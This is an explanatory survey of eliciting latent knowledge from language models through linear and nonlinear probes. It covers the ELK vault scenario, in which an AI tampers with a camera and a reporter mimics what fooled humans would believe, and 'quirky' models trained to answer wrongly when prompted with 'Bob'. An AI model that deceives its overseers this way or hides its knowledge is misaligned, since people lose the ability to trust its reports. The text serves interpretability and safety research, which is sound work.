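# Nonlinear and topological alternatives to linear probes for eliciting latent knowledge

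## What is latent knowledge, and how does a probe try to read it?

Latent knowledge is information that an AI model represents internally, whether or not its output reveals it. A language model may have learned during training that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still answer "Sydney", perhaps because the prompt casts it as a character who is bad at geography, or because the people who rated its earlier answers preferred the popular mistake. Researchers can try to recover the information with a probe, which is a small classifier separate from the model. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and the probe uses some of those numbers to estimate, for example, whether a statement is true.

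Most probes for truth are linear, which means they try to separate true statements from false ones with a flat boundary. Some researchers have tried classifiers whose boundary can bend. Others measure how curved the geometry of the model's internal representations is, or apply persistent homology, a topological technique that records clusters, loops and voids in a cloud of points. Whether these methods find anything that a flat boundary misses depends on what the probe is supposed to find, which is hard to define.

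### The translator and the simulator

The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. At its core, a predictor uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of them would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere.

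So the designers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on situations where people are confident of the answer. As long as those people are right, two very different reporters would fit the training data perfectly. A direct translator expresses the predictor's internal representation of the diamond in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where the reporter is needed. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

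The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two possible worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. Because the footage is identical, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different answers.

Christiano and colleagues consider improving the training data by having a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and label the results, and then by giving that person AI assistance. Each time, a simulator of a better-informed human fits the improved labels just as well. They restrict themselves to what they call the narrow version of the problem, in which a failure counts only if the question is concrete, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model has the right answer available. For instance, the model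 might correctly predict the visible consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose that the feedback is always correct during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce a system that simulates its evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training simulates the evaluator. The first result covers methods that depend on behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from methods that inspect a model's internals as one way forward.

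Probes are such a method, but they do not automatically avoid the problem. A probe that learns from human labels is itself a small reporter, and the labels fit "true" and "people would think it true" equally well. A linear probe has the advantage of being too simple to simulate a person, so it can only read off what the model has already computed. If the model has also computed what people would believe, which is plausible for a model trained on human writing, the probe can read that off too. A more flexible classifier can reach information in more complicated arrangements, but it is also more able to compute an answer that the model never had.

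### What a probe reads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things: a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network processes the vector of each token on its own. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers do not overwrite it. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, write as

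h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = h₍ₗ₎ + F₍ₗ₎(h₍ₗ₎)

where h₍ₗ₎ is the activation that enters layer l and F₍ₗ₎ is whatever that layer computes from it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector at the last layer, so everything relevant to the prediction has to end up there. That is one reason why researchers often probe the last token.

The probe gets the activation and nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

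s(h) = w · h + b

and calls the statement true if s is above a threshold. The vector w is the probe's candidate for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The common linear probes differ only in how they choose w:

- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights.
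- Difference of means sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. This difference is the mean shift.
- Linear discriminant analysis sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. It discounts directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the topic of the sentence.

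*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe without labels. The method pairs each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains the probe so that its probabilities for the two versions add up to about one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so a second term in the loss rewards confident answers.

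Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gets 0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so nobody has to choose a threshold. This is a drawback when measuring transfer, a probe's performance on data it was not trained on. If every score on a new dataset shifts above the old threshold, the probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still call every false statement true.

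### Alice and Bob

The cleanest test of the elicitation problem so far uses models deliberately trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with both correct and systematically wrong labels. For example, the wrong labels in the addition dataset accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make the error if it contained "Bob".

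The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's upcoming output are the same, so a probe could learn either one. This is the same ambiguity as between the translator and the simulator. Bob's prompts separate the two on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, a probe that tracks the truth gets an AUROC near 1, and a probe that tracks the output gets one near 0.

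In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between two AUROC scores a probe closes. The lower score comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the higher score from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's contexts. In their hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The lower score was 0.53, the higher score was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. These percentages reflect how well the probes rank answers, not the share of questions answered correctly.

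| Probe | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on both answers | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on both answers | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

"On both answers" means that the probe gets two activations side by side, one for each possible answer to the question.

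The choice of layer matters a good deal, because some probes switch to tracking the output in later layers. A logistic regression trained directly on Bob's prompts with the correct labels recovered 98% of the gap, so a flat boundary could recover most of the 11% that the probes trained on Alice's prompts missed. Those probes had learned a slightly wrong boundary. This is weak evidence against the need for a nonlinear boundary. But every method in the experiment was linear, including the regression that sets the ceiling, so the experiment doesn't show how much a nonlinear probe would have added.

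It is unclear how far this carries over to a model that misleads people for real, because the name "Bob" acts as a switch and real untruthfulness may have none. Mallen and colleagues point to the worse case of a model that never relies on the truth at all, but whose answers go wrong only on questions that nobody can check. Their main models had only light fine-tuning, and when they updated all the weights instead, the best probe's share in the hard test fell from 76% to 69% (on a set of models that leaves out the largest). With more varied prompt wording, contrast-consistent search on Mistral 7B dropped from 67% to roughly zero, though logistic regression on both answers still reached 83%. Paulo and colleagues got similar results on Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, so the effect is not peculiar to transformers.

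### When is an internal state a belief?

A high AUROC shows that an activation carries information about truth, but more is needed to call that information the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe decodes are reasonably accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. This is a weak test on its own, because the answers in any dataset with settled answers also fit rival properties such as "true and easy to verify online". Coherence means that the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic or probability, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Existing probes have failed this test even on simple negation with "not". Coherence is also not enough on its own, since "most Westerners believe this" is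 about as coherent as "this is true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises a related problem for contrast-consistent search. After the method removes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" wordings, the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

A model uses a representation if it draws on it to determine its output, as a person draws on a belief. We can test for this by changing the representation. If an activation represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, and pushing it towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain, the model was probably using it. Mallen and colleagues ran a version of this test by reflecting activations from one side of a probe's boundary to the other. The difference-of-means direction changed the models' answers far more than the directions from logistic regression or discriminant analysis, although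 the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. So the direction that ranks statements best is not necessarily the one the model uses.

The remaining requirement, uniformity, bears most on nonlinear methods. The representation must be the same across different subjects, and the same decoding scheme must read it in each. If the truth direction points one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, a linear probe fails the requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that uniformity is relative to the tools available. With a good theory of where to look for each kind of belief, a representation that looks piecemeal when read with a linear probe could still count as uniform. Curved and topological methods could therefore meet the requirement, provided that one method works across subjects without a new fit for each.

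They also doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. For strong models, that doubt now looks too pessimistic. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. The outputs included stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to predict some outputs from the others using a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief. This worked well for highly capable models, with a concordance index (a generalisation of AUROC to answers with more than two values) between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case, or a more flexible link between the number and the answers, did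 not detectably improve the predictions. These results leave open how the model represents the belief internally, since a single quantity can vary along a curve or a straight line.

### Truth, belief, confidence and intent

Studies of probes often use the terms "truth" or "honesty" while training on quite different targets. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and as honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A model that takes Sydney for the capital of Australia is honest but wrong if it answers "Sydney", and truthful but dishonest if it answers "Canberra" to mislead someone.

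A probe trained only on the labels "true" and "false" won't necessarily learn how confident a model is in its answer. For example, it may not correctly distinguish a model that gives Canberra a 55% probability of being Australia's capital from one that gives it 99%.

Intent to deceive is even further from truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model does better with accurate beliefs whether it aims to inform or to deceive, so a good belief probe should give the same reading in both cases. Conversely, a detector can flag untruthful behaviour without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues trained an anomaly detector only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

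Latent knowledge can be a specific piece of information, such as a secret word, rather than whether a statement is true or false. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They converted activations from one layer into words and kept the five strongest candidates for each of ten prompts. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among these candidates at least once. A second language model that read only the hints did better, scoring 95% with a single guess per prompt, so it is useful to compare any internal method with simply reading the output.

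For probes of truth, the most common mismatch is between truth and belief. Researchers have labels for what is true but rarely for what a model believes, so they train and score probes on the truth labels. This hardly matters on easy questions, but on hard ones, a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 may be a poor probe, or it may be perfectly reading the beliefs of a poorly informed model.

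## What does it mean for truth to be represented linearly?

Researchers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the input that someone might look for in the activations, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

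These papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another. For truth, four versions matter:

| Version | Claim about truth | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | A flat boundary has true statements on one side and false ones on the other | Even the best linear classifier makes too many errors on new statements of the same kind |
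| Single direction | Changing a statement from false to true always moves the activation in about the same direction | The direction of the change differs from one pair of statements to the next |
| Steering | Adding a vector in that direction makes the model treat false statements as true | The vector changes the model's behaviour no more than a random vector of the same length |
| Additivity | An activation is a sum of features, and truth adds its own vector whatever else is in the sum | What truth adds depends on the topic, the wording or some other feature |

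### Making the claim testable

If "linear" means one direction per feature, the claim that all features are linear looks false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that some models place the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that the more cautious claim, that some features are linear, can't be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant.

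They propose to make the claim about one feature at a time, and to fix the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset before running any test. A feature is then linearly represented if there are weights W and b for which

average of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where x ranges over the dataset, h(x) is the activation at the chosen location, y(x) is the correct label and ε is the error that the researcher has agreed to tolerate. "Truth is linear in language models" does not meet this standard. "At layer 15 of this model, a linear classifier gets at least 95% of these statements about cities right" does, and a single experiment could refute it.

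The formula covers only whether the activation contains the feature in linear form. Lee and colleagues treat whether the model uses the feature as a separate question, one that requires intervening on the activation to answer.

### How the versions come apart

Separability is the easiest version to satisfy. Barring special arrangements such as three points on a line, a flat boundary can divide n points in any way if each has at least n − 1 coordinates. With 1,000 training statements and 4,000 coordinates, a linear probe can therefore fit even random labels perfectly, so it has to be judged by its errors on new statements. If both linear and nonlinear probes fail on new statements, the model may not represent truth at that layer.

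In the single-direction version, changing only the truth of a statement shifts its representation in roughly the same direction for every statement. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". A comparable pair for truth would be "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A linear probe can succeed even if the differences within such pairs have little in common. Suppose the true statement's representation differs from the false one's by (1, 5) in one pair and (1, −5) in another. These differences point in nearly opposite directions, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate ranks the true statement higher in both pairs.

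Researchers test the steering version by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this on 36 datasets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and where the positive and negative examples separated well along the resulting vector. So the first three versions tend to hold or fail together, though none of them guarantees the others. A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence against the steering version if the added vector was small, and a very large vector can degrade the text.

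A steering vector and a probe's weights are both lists with one number per coordinate of the activation, but Yao and colleagues show that they behave differently when the coordinates change. If the steering vector and the weights are both (1, 1) and the first coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, the steering vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe needs weights of (0.1, 1) to give the same scores as before. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, drops from 1 to about 0.2, although the activations hold the same information. That makes it less surprising that the best-ranking directions in the experiments of Mallen and colleagues were not the ones that changed the models' answers most. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles unifies the different notions of linear representation.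 However, as Lee and colleagues note, this proof applies only to a model's last layer, while probes usually work best in the middle layers.

Additivity is a claim about the whole activation, which it describes as a sum:

h = b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Each vector a belongs to one feature, and each number z measures how strongly that feature is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues that the important part of the hypothesis is that features add when they occur together and scale with their intensity. Whether a feature has one dimension or several is a separate question. If intensity stands for the model's confidence, statements the model is more confident in should lie further out in the same direction, so a curved path from "doubtful" to "certain" would count against additivity for truth.

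A feature can be additive without being linearly separable. Suppose that true statements add 1 to some coordinate, questions add 2, and false statements add nothing. True statements then lie between the other two, so no single threshold can pick them out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear methods for reading a model that stores m features, at most k of them active in any one text. A nonlinear method can recover all the features from on the order of k log(m/k) coordinates. A linear method needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), because small interference from each active feature accumulates in the readings of the others. A model could therefore add a fixed vector for truth that a linear probe still reads poorly.

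Interference between features is not always harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia text. The networks often arranged correlated features so that their overlap helped to recover them.

There is some separate evidence for additivity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reasoned that if activations are sums of a few vectors from a fixed stock, then methods that search for these vectors should keep finding the same ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of vectors in a learned dictionary. About 70% of the vectors in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to about 131,000 vectors. The experiments used two text-embedding models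 and do not establish whether truth is one of the vectors in the stock.

### Why equal means defeat a linear probe

Whether a linear probe trained in the usual way can learn anything depends on the mean shift, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that if this difference is zero, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the logistic loss. Conversely, if the averages differ at all, some linear classifier does better, though perhaps only slightly.

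A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average score. The proof uses this property once:

1. Among the true statements, the probe's average loss is at least the loss at their average score. The same goes for the false statements.
2. Because the score is linear, the average score of the true statements is w · μ₁ + b, where μ₁ is their average activation. For the false statements it is w · μ₀ + b.
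3. If μ₁ = μ₀, these two numbers are equal. The probe's loss is then at least the loss from giving every statement that same score, which is a constant guess.

A linear probe can't do better than it would if every activation were moved to the average of its class. If the two averages coincide, all the points would land in the same place, and the probe couldn't distinguish the classes.

The theorem is about the loss and does not cover every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means don't force the AUROC of every linear score to 0.5. Suppose that three quarters of the true statements have the value 1 on some coordinate, the remaining quarter have −3, and all false statements have 0. Both averages are 0, but ranking the statements by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.75. A logistic probe fully fitted to these data would still miss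 the pattern, because it gives every statement the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase a concept from activations. Their method makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, and for a label with two values it removes at most one direction. Equal averages are enough to make every linear probe for truth fail on the same data, however the model stored truth, so this failure doesn't show that truth had a single direction.

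For example, let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and suppose a model stores truth as (y, 0) for statements about cities and as (0, y) for statements about numbers. With equally many of each, the mean shift points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (y/2, −y/2) for cities and (−y/2, y/2) for numbers. A linear probe for both topics together now does no better than chance, while a probe for cities alone still classifies every statement correctly. He et al. saw the same effect in four image models. After they erased one facial attribute across a set of photographs, linear methods could still detect it among photographs that shared another attribute. A better test of the single-direction version is to remove a direction fitted on one topic and probe for truth in another.

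### When the label combines two linear features

Suppose a model reads a statement followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe has to classify that verdict as right or wrong. Let c be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let t be +1 if the appended word is "correct" and −1 if it is "incorrect". For simplicity, let the activation be just (c, t), with all four combinations equally common. The verdict is right when c and t agree, so the label is their product.

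| Statement | Appended word | Activation (c, t) | Label c × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "correct" | (1, 1) | 1 |
| False | "incorrect" | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| True | "incorrect" | (1, −1) | −1 |
| False | "correct" | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both the right and the wrong verdicts, so by the theorem a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. We can check this directly. A linear probe gives each item the score w₁c + w₂t + b. The scores of the two right verdicts sum to 2b, and so do the scores of the two wrong ones. So the right verdicts cannot both score above a threshold while the wrong ones both score below it.

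With the logistic loss, a constant guess of 50% has an average loss of about 0.69 per item, compared with about 0.91 for weights of (1, 1) with b = 0. Training pushes the weights to zero. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights, because both classes' scores are symmetric around b. Someone could still place a boundary by hand that classifies three of the four cases correctly, since accuracy is not a convex loss. Multiplying the two coordinates classifies all four correctly, and a small neural network can learn to do that.

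The model represents truth linearly, although someone who saw only these results might conclude otherwise. Since c is the first coordinate, a linear probe trained to predict whether the statement is true would be perfect, and turning a false statement into a true one always adds the same vector, (2, 0). The nonlinearity comes from the label. One way to discover this is to hold t fixed. The label equals c among the items that end in "correct" and −c among those that end in "incorrect", so a separate linear probe for each word works perfectly.

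The answer can also change from layer to layer. If a later layer computes the product and stores it as a third coordinate, (c, t, ct), a linear probe can read the label there. The model may not need this step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) discusses an arrangement with one cluster of points in each quadrant, where no linear probe can read the label. A classifier with four possible outputs, each with its own linear score, can still identify the quadrant by picking the highest score, and the quadrant determines the label. A language model's output layer similarly computes a linear score for every possible token. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the model can't act on the information.

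A very similar case arose with a model trained on the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) found that nonlinear probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) then showed that the model represents the board linearly from the point of view of the player to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". A disc's color follows the same agreement pattern as c and t: it is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move.

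In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for black and white scored about 75% at every layer, while the accuracy of probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 91% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. The 75% may reflect little knowledge of colour, because if half of the squares are empty, a probe that recognises the empty ones and guesses the colour of every disc also scores 75%.

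### When the classes differ only in spread

Two classes can also share a mean because one surrounds the other. Suppose true and false statements are both normally distributed around 0 on some coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones. This might happen if statements can be false in many ways. The means are equal, so a trained linear probe again gives a constant guess, and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5.

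Squaring the coordinate gives a useful score, with an AUROC of about 0.80, because large values in either direction suggest a false statement. If two independent coordinates follow the same pattern, the sum of their squares reaches an AUROC of 0.90, and with ten it exceeds 0.99. So a difference in spread that looks modest on any one coordinate can make a nonlinear probe almost perfect while linear probes do no better than chance.

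This is a better candidate for a nonlinear feature than the agreement example. True statements lie close to a centre and false ones lie on both sides of it, so no single vector turns all the false statements into true ones. Lee and colleagues list a real case with a similar shape, in which recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers.

But it is not always clear whether a feature is nonlinear or only its label is. Suppose the false statements at one extreme were outdated and those at the other were invented. "Outdated" and "invented" might then each be linear features, and "false" a label that covers both. Before calling truth nonlinear, it makes sense to try linear probes on such narrower labels, and to hold fixed whatever else varies in the data, such as the appended word. If a nonlinear probe still does better than a linear one within each of these groups, that is much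 stronger evidence for a nonlinear feature.

Even then, the probe may have computed an answer that the model never computed. In the agreement example, the activation contains c and t, but the nonlinear probe has to compute their product.

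## What is the evidence that truth is a linear feature?

The case for a linear truth feature began with simple, undisputed statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of these statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y". They recorded the activations of three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, as the models read each statement. They chose facts that the models were very likely to know, so that a probe's failure would be evidence about how the model represents truth and not just about what it didn't know.

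To find out where a model might store the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark compared two prompts. One claimed that Toronto is in Canada and the other that Chicago is, and both ended with "This statement is:". They copied single activations from the true prompt into the false one and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying mattered at the name of the city, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A full stop has nothing to do with geography, so whatever the model stores there about the claim must have come from earlier tokens. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the activations at the full stop.

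In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") also classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, even though the two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false.

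One rival explanation is that the probes detect likely text instead of true text. This is hard to rule out using plain statements about cities, because their truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For negated statements about cities, the correlation is −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must have picked up something other than probability.

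They also tested whether the models use the direction. They showed a model two labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, and shifted the activations at the end of that statement along the probe's direction. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With a difference-of-means direction trained on statements about cities and their negations, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data gave 0.33 and 0.52, although its probes classified the Spanish statements about as well.

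This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. In the same model, the difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) for statements about Spanish words. And since all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, the experiments can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

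### Negation and the second direction

The directions that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, though in the largest model both kinds of statement shared one direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements often failed on sentences with "not".

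Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with a second direction. They model the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

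A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two vectors and learns their sum, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the step from false to true runs along t_G − t_P. The product of the sum and the difference is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so whether the probe transfers depends on which vector is longer. If they are equally long, it learns nothing useful about negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the backwards case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

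The second direction, t_P, can be read as tracking whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Paris and Japan. On this reading, the activation is still a sum of two features, one for this association and one for truth, which is consistent with the linear view.

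Truth in these sentences is the product of association and polarity, the same agreement pattern as in the earlier example with "correct" and "incorrect". Since t_G works on both kinds of sentence, the model seems to have already computed this product. Marks and Tegmark also found that, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, affirmative and negated statements about cities separate along opposite directions in early layers, along perpendicular ones somewhat later, and finally along the same one. The equation also predicts this pattern if the early layers hold only the association and t_G grows until it dominates.

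Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families. On new topics, a detector that scores statements along t_G and adjusts its threshold for polarity was 94% accurate, as was logistic regression. They also tested both methods on replies that LLaMA3-8B wrote in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. The detector correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

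Bürger and colleagues also asked whether two directions are enough. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" to the data revealed no important third direction. However, they analysed only the averages of the true and false statements on each topic, so they could not have detected any pattern in which those two averages are the same. They therefore leave open whether other kinds of statement would reveal nonlinear structure.

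### Why a model might learn to represent truth

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why they should represent truth at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers one explanation, based on a one-layer transformer. In the model's training data, true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Real text plausibly has this property, since an encyclopaedia is mostly accurate throughout, while a conspiracy website makes many false claims.

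A model trained on such data can predict better if it tracks whether the text has been true so far. Suppose that half of all texts are reliable and the other half fill in each fact at random from 100 options. A model that has learned the facts but doesn't track reliability does best by giving the correct option a probability of about 50% every time. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, is about 3.0. If it uses the truth of the first statement in a text to predict the second, it can give the correct option nearly all the probability in reliable texts and spread the probability evenly across the options in the others, which lowers the loss to about 2.3.

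The small transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false statements linearly, at which point its predictions improved. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models. Their account shows one way a linear truth feature can arise, but not that large models acquire it this way. It also suggests that such a feature might partly track how reliable a text is, not just whether the latest statement is true.

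### How much of the signal is a mean shift?

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It tests probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using HaluEval-Dialogue, FaithDial and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. All tests use the paired-answer setting, in which the model reads prepared correct and incorrect answers instead of writing its own. The probes saw only the last token's activation. The scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

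| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The first row scores each answer by its position along the line between the two class averages. Most of the 0.118 gap between this method and the best linear probe can be explained without nonlinear structure. Linear discriminant analysis should improve on this method, but it depends on the covariance matrix of the activations.

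With about 4,000 coordinates per activation, that matrix has about eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from several thousand examples. Shrinkage reduces the noise by blending the estimate with a much simpler matrix. It closed 73% of the gap while keeping the boundary flat and using no new kind of information. The remaining 0.032 could reflect classes that are not normally distributed or a better choice of penalty. Either way, penalised logistic regression, which is also linear, closes it.

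Answer length is unlikely to explain the result, since length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. The result also holds across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The penalised linear probe scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on these models, and generally scored higher on larger ones.

### What happens after the mean shift is gone

Lee, Seo and Lim then removed the mean shift from the activations, and the AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They take this to confirm that detection requires the mean shift. But the theorem about equal means implies that a linear classifier will fail here, however the model stores truth. The score could differ slightly from 0.5 only because they estimated the means on the training data and tested on other data.

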